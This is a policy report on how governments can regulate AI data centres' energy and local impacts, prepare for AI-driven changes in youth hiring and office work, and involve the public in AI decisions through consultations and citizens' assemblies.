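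In the United States, the main control on these turbines is the air permit. Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, for about a year without one, on the view that temporary units were exempt. In July 2025 the county health department permitted 15 turbines, with limits on their emissions. Campaigners had counted as many as 35 in aerial photographs. The permit's own effect on pollution is hard to judge, because the site was also getting more power from the grid by then. The case shows that an exemption for temporary equipment can cover a whole power station, so governments should close such exemptions before developers arrive. Air permits also tend to focus on local air pollution, and a turbine with good filters still emits carbon dioxide.

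Siting rules determine where data centres may go and what they may displace. In west London, a cluster of data centres contributed to a shortage of grid capacity. From 2022, some housing developers learned they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection because of the shortage. Grid operators had allocated capacity to whoever applied first. A planning authority could instead reserve some capacity for homes, or steer data centres towards places with spare power.

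Some American counties are restricting data centre development. Urbano reports that Prince William County in Virginia is moving to end "by-right" development, under which a data centre that fits the zoning needs no special approval, and that Woodford County has adopted Kentucky's first permanent ban. Planners could also consider distance from a town, but they may find few suitable sites. Of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, Kauf counts 19 within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

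### The moratoria of 2026

Many American communities have stopped approving data centres while they write such rules. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that by early November 2026, researchers at a University of Virginia lab had reviewed more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states. They recorded 73 new moratoria in June, 66 in July, 57 in August and 28 in September. The total for June through August was higher than for the previous five months. The most common length is one year.

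Other counts differ, mainly because they measure other things or stop earlier. In July, the law firm Jones Day (2026) said more than 100 municipalities had adopted or considered a moratorium, which looks too low beside the Virginia lab's monthly figures. Voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres by 4 November, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls, according to figures from the election site Ballotpedia reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

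New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres. Hochul's executive order of 14 July covers those that can draw at least 50 megawatts. State officials must stop reviewing incomplete applications for environmental permits while another department studies the effects of such sites, as Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* explains. The pause ends when the new standards are ready or after a year, whichever comes first. It could affect a lot of construction, since developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts to the state's grid by May, according to the law firm Linklaters. The legislature had passed a broader bill covering sites of 20 megawatts or more, but Hochul had not signed it when she issued the order, Quartz (2026) reports.

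Maine nearly acted first. Its legislature approved an 18-month pause, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April. She supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed one that exempted a project at a former paper mill in Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute, a policy research centre in New York. By July, at least 14 states had introduced or considered statewide restrictions, and their aims were quite different. The Star's *A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026) lists a Michigan resolution that would only suspend state incentives and a Maryland bill that would ban construction until lawmakers decide how to pair data centres with power plants.

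So far, the local bans have delayed little. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 GW, equal to about 6% of the 38 GW due to come online in 2027. The true effect may be larger, because a count of delayed projects leaves out those that developers moved elsewhere. Geography may also explain the low figure. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, found that most of the bans are in metropolitan areas, while more of the new facilities are going to rural ones.

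A moratorium is most useful if a council spends the time writing rules. Edmond, in Oklahoma, has extended its pause until June 2027 to assess possible regulations, and Memphis is working on permanent ones. Many of the one-year moratoria passed in the summer of 2026 will expire the following summer, and a council without rules by then will have to extend its ban or go back to the old system. Federal law is unlikely to make that decision for councils. On 3 December, President Trump signed a law to speed up federal permits for infrastructure, but data centres seldom need federal permits, so states and localities keep most of the control. The Data Center Moratorium Act would change that, but it has not become law.

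### Efficiency, savings elsewhere and sites moving abroad

One objection to all these rules is that better technology will solve the problem anyway. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now, so the footprint of a single chatbot question is the wrong thing to worry about.

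But total consumption has kept rising. AI-focused data centres used about 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If each task took a tenth of the energy, they must have done the equivalent of about 15 times as much work. Some of that work was more demanding: making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. Cheaper computing also encourages people to use more of it. The IEA's forecast of 950 TWh already includes efficiency gains, so governments should not count them again as a reason to do nothing.

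AI may also cut emissions in other industries by helping factories waste less energy and grid operators carry more power on existing lines. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy that the world's final users consume. That is equivalent to about 3,600 TWh of electricity, nearly four times the forecast for data centres in 2030. However, the estimate assumes that companies overcome shortages of data and digital skills, and policies to encourage such uses cover less than half of the world's energy demand. Driverless cars could also increase energy use by drawing passengers away from public transport. The agency estimates that faster economic growth from AI would raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which could cancel the saving.

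Even if AI delivered the full saving, that would be a weak argument against regulating data centres. A cement works that uses AI to burn less fuel saves the same amount whether the AI runs on wind or coal power. The people who live beside a data centre's turbines are also unlikely to benefit from the cement works' lower bills.

Strict rules could push some data centres abroad, but probably not many, because they add little to a project's cost. Fortune (2026) reports that companies and the Trump administration argue that state rules will cost jobs and help China. At $60 per megawatt-hour, however, the 1-gigawatt site would spend about $420 million a year on electricity. Requirements that raised this bill by a fifth would add $84 million, which is little for a project that costs tens of billions of dollars to build and equip. Delay is more expensive, because the chips lose value while they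 wait for power. A government that wants clean data centres without driving them away should therefore set demanding standards and decide on applications quickly.

If a site does move, the effect on the climate depends on where it goes. Moving the example site from the mixed grid to one that runs mostly on coal would add about 3.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while moving it to a very clean grid would save 2.1 million. Local harms differ because moving the site can be enough to solve the problem. If a water permit sends a data centre from a shrinking aquifer to a rainy region with plenty of water, the permit has achieved its purpose, even if that region is in another country.

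## How should governments prepare for changes in work and income?

The jobs that AI might change are mostly in offices. Researchers in the United States, France and Canada have looked for signs that AI is displacing office workers, either by replacing people in existing jobs or by reducing openings for new workers. None has found mass unemployment, but several have found that young people get fewer openings in the occupations where AI can do the most. Most government help goes to people who have lost a job, so it may not reach young people who were never hired.

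### What the employment studies found

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do, divided them into five groups, and compared 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups with people of the same age in the other three.

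Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of these young people fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs, because almost half of the gap comes from growth in the other occupations. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

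Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The gap for young workers was mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them do the work themselves. The gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

This does not prove that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the difference between occupations also began before ChatGPT. Another possible explanation is remote work, which weakens employers' incentive to hire young people, according to research described in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the gap after accounting for remote work and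 interest rates, and after leaving out technology firms. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in their summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

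In October 2026 France's central bank, the Banque de France, published *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. The paper combines official French records of hires and departures from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of how firms use AI. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, which reports on the paper, hires of people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts fell by 28% after November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as translation and journalism, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. The exposed occupations now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year. However, firms that use AI intensively have about the same total employment as other firms.

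Hiring can fall this much without a visible drop in headcount because fewer people are leaving their jobs too. Departures from permanent jobs fell by 23% in the exposed occupations and 6% in the others. Suppose an occupation used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100. After changes like those in France, it would hire 72 and lose 77. It would shrink by only five people a year, but a graduate looking for work would find 28 fewer openings.

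Statistics Canada is more sceptical, having found little sign in a November 2026 study that AI was behind the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to the news site Head Topics. The agency had reported in January that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI (*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, 2026).

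### Why they can all be right

The three groups of researchers measured different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young employees and compared occupations, while Bergeaud and colleagues counted hires and departures. Statistics Canada asked whether AI explains a general decline. If a weak economy reduced hiring everywhere and AI reduced it somewhat further in certain occupations, AI would explain the difference between occupations well but little of the total decline.

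Canada fits that description fairly well. Its employers were doing little hiring or firing. In the three months to November 2025, the hiring rate was 22% below its 2017–2019 average and the layoff rate was 9% below, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Yet Bank of Canada researchers found a gap that resembles the American one. The Logic reports their estimate that the difference in job-finding rates between the workers most and least exposed to AI grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025. The two groups lost or left their jobs at almost the same rate. The researchers warn that AI alone may not be the cause.

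Studies of individual firms can be more encouraging. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found that French firms' employment and sales rose after they adopted AI. Employment grew with some uses, such as computer security, and fell with others, such as administrative work. But a firm that adopts AI may be taking customers from one that has not, so its growth is weak evidence of how AI affects the number of jobs in the country. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms for the Banque de France in early 2026 and found that the firms expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

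### Four families of policy

*Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report from the American think tank Brookings, sorts possible policies into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. A compulsory notice period before layoffs is a brake because it gives people time. A tax credit for employers who train staff to work with AI is a steer because it influences how firms use the technology. Unemployment insurance is a buffer against lost income. A public fund that pays every resident a share of AI profits would be a shift, since people would depend less on wages.

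Governments have used most of these tools for decades, mainly to help people who lost work to recessions, foreign competition or earlier machines. There is a good deal of evidence on how well the tools work, but none from a period when machines could do most office work.

### Better data and layoff notices

The best American figures come from a private payroll company because official surveys either leave out the necessary details or are too small to track 22-year-olds in specific occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguished uses of AI that automate work from uses that assist workers by relying on Anthropic's records of how people use its model Claude. A government that depends on such data could lose access if a company stopped sharing it.

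American employers already report each worker's pay to their state every quarter, but most states do not ask for the worker's occupation. Adding that question would be a cheap improvement. With the answers, and ages from existing records, statisticians could see within months whether firms had stopped hiring junior accountants, for example.

Layoff notices are less informative. American employers with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closure. In March 2025, New York State added a box to its form for employers to tick if automation had contributed. None of the companies that filed in the first few months ticked it. An employer gains nothing by ticking the box, and may not know whether automation contributed if sales were also falling. More importantly, the notices don't cover decisions not to hire, such as when a company takes on fewer graduates.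 A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act of 2025, would also make large employers report positions they had left unfilled because of AI. Reduced hiring is the right thing to look for, but counting hires would be more reliable than asking companies about their motives.

The notice period is still worth having because it gives workers two months to look for another job while they are being paid.

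### Unemployment benefits that extend themselves

Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. A permanent programme called Extended Benefits adds more weeks when a state's unemployment is high, without a new law from Congress. States can opt into a rule that adds 13 weeks when the unemployment rate averages at least 6.5% over three months and is at least 110% of the rate in the same months of either of the previous two years. At 8%, claimants can get 20 extra weeks.

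Comparing the unemployment rate with earlier years suits a recession, but AI displacement might not go away. Suppose a state's rate doubles from 4% to 8% in 2027 and stays there. The extra weeks of unemployment benefits start in 2027 and continue in 2028, because 8% is still twice the 2026 rate. They stop in 2029, although just as many people are out of work, because the rate is no higher than in the previous two years. Congress had to relax the comparison temporarily in 2010 for this reason.

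Other automatic triggers have the opposite weakness and can miss a slow rise in unemployment. In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019), the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending money to households when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. That would detect a sudden slump early. But if AI added 0.03 points a month, unemployment would rise by only 0.36 points a year, and the payments would never start, even after a total increase of 1.8 points over five years. A trigger for AI displacement should therefore depend on the level of unemployment as well as how fast it rises, and it should not switch off just because unemployment has stayed high for a long time.

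Some economists worry that longer unemployment benefits discourage people from looking for work. Rothstein's *Unemployment Insurance and Job Search in the Great Recession* (2011) found that Congress's extension of benefits to up to 99 weeks raised the unemployment rate by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points in early 2011, when about 9% of the workforce was unemployed.

The larger problem is that American unemployment insurance requires previous earnings, so a graduate who has never had a job gets nothing, however long the benefits last. Britain and Australia have means-tested benefits that do not require a work history. Such benefits would reach the people who appear to be at risk in the employment studies.

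### Retraining

Large American retraining programmes have had disappointing results, though politicians of most parties like retraining. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) describes a randomised trial of the main federal programme with more than 30,000 job seekers in 28 areas. People who could get individual help from a counsellor earned more than people who got only basic services. Also offering them money for training made no measurable difference to earnings over 30 months. However, many people in the comparison groups found training elsewhere, so the trial tested the extra funding more than the value of training itself.

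Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, is the closest American precedent for a similar scheme for AI. It paid for training and longer unemployment benefits. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with similar unemployed people and found that, four years after losing their jobs, the participants were earning about $3,300 a year less.

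Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) is more encouraging. Some government investigators approved many more applications than others, so Hyman could compare workers whose approval depended largely on which investigator happened to handle their case. Approval raised a worker's earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, although the yearly gain had faded to zero by the end. This is probably the better estimate, because people who chose to enter the programme may have started with worse prospects.

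Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress allowed to stop taking new workers in 2022, required applicants to show that they had lost their jobs because of foreign trade. It would be harder to show that AI caused a job loss, so a scheme for AI displacement would do better to accept anyone who has lost a job, or failed to find a first one, whatever the cause.

Smaller programmes that train people for a specific industry do much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes that select applicants, teach them skills for an industry and help them find work in it, and found that earnings rose by roughly an eighth to a third. But these programmes turn many applicants away, and most of their students had been on low wages, so a 50-year-old translator might gain less.

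Nobody can be sure which occupations will still have openings when a two-year course ends. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young people fell in occupations that depend on knowledge people can learn from a textbook, while employment of experienced workers grew in occupations that depend on knowledge acquired through practice. This is some evidence for favouring training on the job over training in a classroom. But people usually get their practice in the junior posts that employers are now cutting.

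A government can pay for such posts directly. Britain's Future Jobs Fund, which ran from 2009 to 2011, paid up to £6,500 for each six-month job it created, mainly for 18- to 24-year-olds who had been unemployed for some time. The British government's 2012 evaluation found that two years after starting, participants were 11 percentage points more likely to have an unsubsidised job than similar young people. A ministry could set up a similar scheme fairly quickly, and it would fit the evidence of 2026 better than another programme for laid-off workers. However, the original fund was designed for a recession, when employers could expect to need more junior staff again.

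### Wage insurance

Many displaced workers find another job but earn less in it. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan showed in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) that long-serving employees in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs still earned about 25% less after more than five years. Wage insurance temporarily pays part of the difference, which makes it easier for workers to accept a lower-paying job.

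Suppose a claims handler loses a $60,000 job and takes one at $42,000. The scheme pays half of the gap for two years, up to a total of $10,000, the same terms that Trade Adjustment Assistance offered to workers over 50. The worker receives $9,000 in the first year, which is half of the $18,000 gap, and the remaining $1,000 in the second. Total income is $51,000 in the first year, $43,000 in the second, and $42,000 after that.

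The result changes a great deal with the new wage:

| New situation | First-year payment | Second-year payment | Share of two-year loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job at $50,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 50% |
| Job at $42,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 | 28% |
| Job at $25,000 | $10,000 | $0 | 14% |
| No job | $0 | $0 | 0% |

Because of the cap, the wage insurance scheme covers small losses better than large ones. If no comparable jobs exist and the claims handler takes a warehouse job at $25,000, the payments reach the cap after about seven months. A government could raise the cap or pay for longer, but wage insurance would still give nothing to people who can't find work, or to new graduates, who have no earlier wage to insure.

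Wage insurance seems to help when there is work. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above the American scheme's age cutoff with workers just below it. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned roughly $18,000 more over four years. The scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. An earlier Canadian trial, the Earnings Supplement Project of the 1990s, was less successful. The government offered to replace 75% of lost earnings for up to two years for people who found a full-time job within 26 weeks. This raised full-time employment by only about four percentage points and saved very little on unemployment benefits.

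The cost is at least easy to limit. A scheme on the American terms would cost $10 billion over two years if a million people each received the full $10,000.

### Taxes on work and on machines

Tax systems often favour software over staff. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of more than 25% and investment in equipment and software at about 5%. This gap may lead a firm to replace an employee with a system that is no better at the job. Congress widened the gap in 2025 by permanently allowing firms to deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it.

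A government could narrow the gap between taxes on labor and taxes on capital by cutting payroll taxes, perhaps only for new workers under 25, and by making firms spread their deductions for investment over several years. The first change would reduce revenue and the second would discourage some useful investment, but neither would require officials to decide what counts as AI, whereas a direct tax on AI use would. Computing power is easy to measure, but a charge on it would fall equally on a hospital that uses it to read scans faster and a firm that uses it to send junk mail.

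Amodei recommends tax incentives for avoiding layoffs, but much of the money would go to employers who had no plans to dismiss anyone. Governments also need to think about where their revenue comes from, because if profits grow at the expense of wages, countries that fund pensions and health care through payroll taxes will have less money just as more people need help.

### Cash payments and public funds

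If people earn less from wages, governments may have to give them money. Trials of unconditional cash have mostly failed to show that it leads to better jobs, but they have not shown that recipients stop working either.

In the largest recent American trial of a guaranteed income, whose funders included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that the larger payment reduced participation in the workforce by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients' income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,500 a year relative to the comparison group, and they did not move into better jobs. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a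 month in 2017 and 2018, without requiring them to look for work. The recipients worked about six days a year more than other unemployed people and reported better wellbeing, although a change in the benefit rules during the second year makes the employment result hard to interpret.

These trials are a weak guide to a future with much less work. The recipients lived among people with ordinary jobs, they knew the money would stop, and nobody had to pay higher taxes to fund the payments.

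Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a permanent annual dividend from a state investment fund built on oil revenue. In many recent years the dividend has been between $1,000 and $2,000. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found no effect on overall employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. A government could set up a similar AI fund, put tax revenue or shares in AI companies into it, and pay out part of the return. This would also give the state a financial interest in the growth of those companies.

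If the fund paid out $100 billion annually, each of the roughly 267 million American adults would get about $375 a year. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year, more than half of federal revenue. Those payments would be affordable only if AI made the economy much larger and the government could tax the gains.

Many governments could not easily tax the profits of frontier AI developers, because those developers are mostly American and Chinese. France, for example, may lose translation jobs to a company whose profits appear in California. It could still tax what French customers spend on AI, or buy shares in companies around the world, as Norway does with its oil money. Building such a fund takes time. Even with oil revenue coming in, Alaska paid its first dividend six years after creating its fund in 1976.

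### Slow and fast displacement

American employers lay off or dismiss about 20 million people in an ordinary year, and most of those people find other work. If AI displaced 1% of the country's roughly 160 million workers each year, it would add 1.6 million people, or 8%, to that number. Existing programmes such as training and job-search help could deal with this if governments funded them properly. The United States spends about 0.1% of its national income on such programmes, while Denmark spends well over ten times that share.

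Many economists expect something like this slower case. Economists at the Canadian bank TD think gradual change is more likely than widespread job losses, according to BNN Bloomberg's *TD Economics sees AI-induced 'job apocalypse' as unlikely despite concerns* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu predicts much smaller productivity gains from AI than Brynjolfsson does. Economists at the French finance ministry are less certain. They point out in DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that AI can replace workers but can also create demand for labour by raising productivity, and that nobody knows which effect will be larger. In either case, they want the state to support people who have to change occupation.

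AI could displace 10% of American workers in one year if the AI Futures Project is right about white-collar work. Paying those 16 million people unemployment benefits of $450 a week for a year would cost about $374 billion, compared with roughly $35 billion in an ordinary year. Congress could borrow that much, as it did in 2020, but the other tools depend on jobs that would no longer exist. Colleges would be retraining people for occupations that were also shrinking, and wage insurance would pay nothing to most of them. Notice periods would give them 60 days to look for work alongside millions of others. Only income that does not depend on finding a job would still help everyone affected, whether from much longer unemployment benefits or a general cash payment.

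Anthropic's June 2026 framework tries to cover both cases with separate responses for unemployment of 5%, 10% and beyond. The company's earlier paper, *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), similarly suggested training grants and tax incentives for keeping staff in almost any scenario, taxes on computing power if disruption was moderate, and national funds with stakes in AI companies if it was severe. Linking stronger measures to worse conditions is sensible because a government then doesn't have to commit trillions of dollars based on a forecast.

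The thresholds are less convincing. American unemployment peaked at 10% in October 2009, after the financial crisis, and a government that waited for that figure would act late. The rate also leaves out people who give up looking for a first job or stay at university because they cannot find one. The Bank of Canada's researchers measured a gap in how quickly exposed workers find jobs, which would give an earlier warning.

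Anthropic has a stake in these policies because it sells the systems that may displace workers, and compensating those workers afterwards suits the company better than limits on what it can sell. But it would presumably have to pay some of the taxes it discusses, and Amodei promises "substantial financial backing" for the framework. Governments can use the tiered design and still ask economists with no stake in AI sales to choose the thresholds and set the tax rates.

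Governments also need a way to deliver the money. When the pandemic closed much of the American economy in 2020, Congress wanted to replace people's lost wages. Many states' computer systems were too old to calculate a different supplement for each person, so everyone on unemployment benefits got the same extra $600 a week, and many received more than they had earned at work. Others waited weeks for a first payment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated that fraudsters had taken between $100 billion and $135 billion. A government that can verify identities, has up-to-date bank details and can calculate a payment from last month's wages could respond to rapid job losses within weeks. The same system would also be useful in an ordinary recession.

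## How can the public take part, and does it change decisions?

Taxing AI profits, approving a data centre and supporting people who lose work all leave some people better off than others, but few of the published agendas explain how ordinary residents could influence these decisions. Governments can involve residents in several ways, which differ mainly in how much power residents get.

### From information to veto

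Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in city programmes, complained in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that officials often invited people to take part without giving them any power. She ranked the forms of participation by how much residents could affect the outcome. A shorter version of her ladder has five steps.

| Form | What residents can do | What officials still control | Example |
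|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Find out what the government is doing | The whole decision | A public register of the AI systems that agencies use |
| Consultation | Comment on a plan | The questions and the decision | An online questionnaire or a planning hearing |
| Deliberation | Hear evidence, discuss it and recommend | The decision, ideally with a duty to reply | A citizens' assembly |
| Shared decision | Vote with officials or negotiate terms | Part of the decision | A contract between residents and a developer |
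| Veto | Block a plan | The power to propose another one | A binding referendum |

People who don't know that software assessed their benefit claim can hardly object to it. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five require the government to disclose its own algorithmic systems.

Deliberation gives residents no more legal power than consultation does, since a government can ignore either. But it produces better advice, because it shows what a cross-section of people think once they have heard the arguments, rather than the existing opinions of whoever chooses to reply.

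### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers might send 10,000 invitations to random addresses and get 400 acceptances. They then draw 100 names from these so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The members may still be more willing than most people to give up their weekends, so good organisers pay them and provide childcare.

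The members first hear from experts and campaigners who disagree with one another, and can usually ask for other witnesses. They discuss the evidence in small groups, with a facilitator who stops confident speakers from dominating, then draft recommendations and vote on them. The government should then reply to each recommendation and give reasons for any it rejects, which is easy to neglect once the members have gone home.

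A deliberative poll uses a similar process to measure how opinions change. A representative sample answers a questionnaire, hears both sides, discusses the issues and answers the questionnaire again. More than 700 people took part in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers*, a poll on the state's future. Researchers also questioned two control groups, only one of which saw the video briefing, so they could separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefing.

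Citizens' assemblies can influence major decisions. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended much wider access to abortion, and the following year 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. An Irish parliamentary committee has twice recommended an assembly on AI. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* covers the first recommendation, and Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the second, made in June 2026. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes researchers' call for a permanent AI assembly in Britain.

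### Recent exercises on AI

In 2026, California invited every resident to answer questions about AI through a state programme called Engaged California. The questionnaire was open from 7 May to 2 July and covered the job market and people's own work (Engaged California, *Impact of AI on work*, 2026). Organisers then held small online discussions, choosing members by lottery from people who had answered the questionnaire and volunteered (California Office of Data and Innovation, *California wants to hear from you on AI*). A lottery among volunteers cannot correct for the absence of people who never heard about the programme. The programme's director told Government Technology that the results depend on how well the state publicises it.

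Engaged California's *What we heard* reports over 2,700 participants, fewer than one Californian in 14,000. The state asked about work, but the most popular themes went well beyond it. Participants wanted to hold AI companies accountable for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and set rules for where and how AI can be used, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026).

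It is hard to tell whether this changed policy. An executive order tells agencies to use the findings "to the extent practicable", which gives them wide discretion. On 18 November, five weeks after publishing the residents' views, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for independent oversight of AI companies and emergency powers to shut down dangerous models. These would make companies more accountable, as residents had asked. But state agencies and independent experts worked on them under an order from September, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), so they might have proposed the same measures without the residents' input. A reply to each of the residents' main ideas would make any influence easier to trace.

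Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked how the county government should use AI, a narrower question that it had the power to act on. Forty randomly selected residents met over three weekends and considered bias, accuracy, efficiency and the environmental effects of data centres. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. It is too early to know how many the county will carry out.

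In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals on AI in a citizens' assembly run by the EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva (EPFL AI Center, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*, 2026). A survey of 734 people informed their work. Neither organiser can put the proposals into law.

National governments have mostly preferred open consultations. In October 2025, Canada held a 30-day consultation on its AI strategy, and more than 11,000 people replied. Civil-society groups thought it was rushed and too focused on industry, so they started their own "People's Consultation".

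A British consultation on AI and copyright, which opened in December 2024, had a clearer effect. The government's preferred plan would have let companies train AI on published work unless the owner opted out. Only 3% of people who answered the online survey supported this, while 88% wanted companies to get a licence in every case. Ministers backed away from the plan, though the consultation was probably not the only reason. They were also under pressure from famous musicians and from the House of Lords, which had repeatedly voted against the government.

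Companies have used deliberative polls. In 2023, Meta and the Stanford lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. Meta chose the subject and was free to decide what to do with the answers.

The UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and governments, companies and other organisations held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue can only advise governments, and ordinary residents have no guaranteed place in it. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to add local assemblies and a global one, through which residents would advise the Dialogue. Three weeks after the Geneva meeting, the campaign published recommendations for the next one.

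### Two older tests

Two debates from before the AI boom are more useful for judging influence, because governments have had time to act on them or not.

In the summer of 2003, the British government paid for a national debate called *GM Nation?* on whether to allow farmers to grow genetically modified crops commercially. There were more than 600 meetings, and about 37,000 people returned feedback forms. More than half of them said they never wanted such crops in Britain. The organisers also recruited 77 people who had not been active on the issue. These people were less hostile at first, but became more worried as they learned more. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues evaluated the debate in *A Deliberative Future?* (2004) and found that the wider public was more ambivalent than the people who had filled in the forms.

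In March 2004 the government nevertheless approved one type of modified maize in principle, under strict conditions. It opposed modified beet and oilseed rape because trials had shown that the way farmers managed these crops harmed wildlife. The results came out after the debate ended, and they explain the government's decision better than the feedback forms do. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents of the crops got most of what they wanted, though the government had not accepted their main argument.

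President Emmanuel Macron made a stronger promise to France's citizens' convention on climate. He said he would submit its proposals "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the officials who write regulations. From October 2019 to June 2020, the convention's 150 members, chosen by lot, worked on how to cut emissions fairly by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030. Lawyers helped them turn many of their ideas into legal text.

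The members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate produced 149 proposals, and President Macron rejected three almost at once, including a tax on large dividends. Other proposals became law in weaker forms. The members wanted to end domestic flights where a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the climate law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. A proposed constitutional amendment failed because the two houses of parliament could not agree on its wording. When the members met again in early 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its response.

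The convention changed French law, though by less than Macron had promised. Counts of successful proposals vary widely, mainly because people disagree about whether to include the weakened ones. Still, anyone can compare the four-hour proposal with the law that followed, which is much harder to do with California's broad themes.

### Decisions about data centres

Residents often have more power over a data centre than over national AI policy, because local councils control land use. They usually take part through a public hearing, where each person speaks for a few minutes before elected officials vote. In December 2023, officials in Prince William County, Virginia, heard about 27 hours of arguments over the Digital Gateway, a huge data-centre development, then narrowly approved it. In August 2025 a judge cancelled the approval because the county had not advertised the hearing properly, so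 the legal right to proper notice had helped opponents more than speaking at the hearing. The developers appealed.

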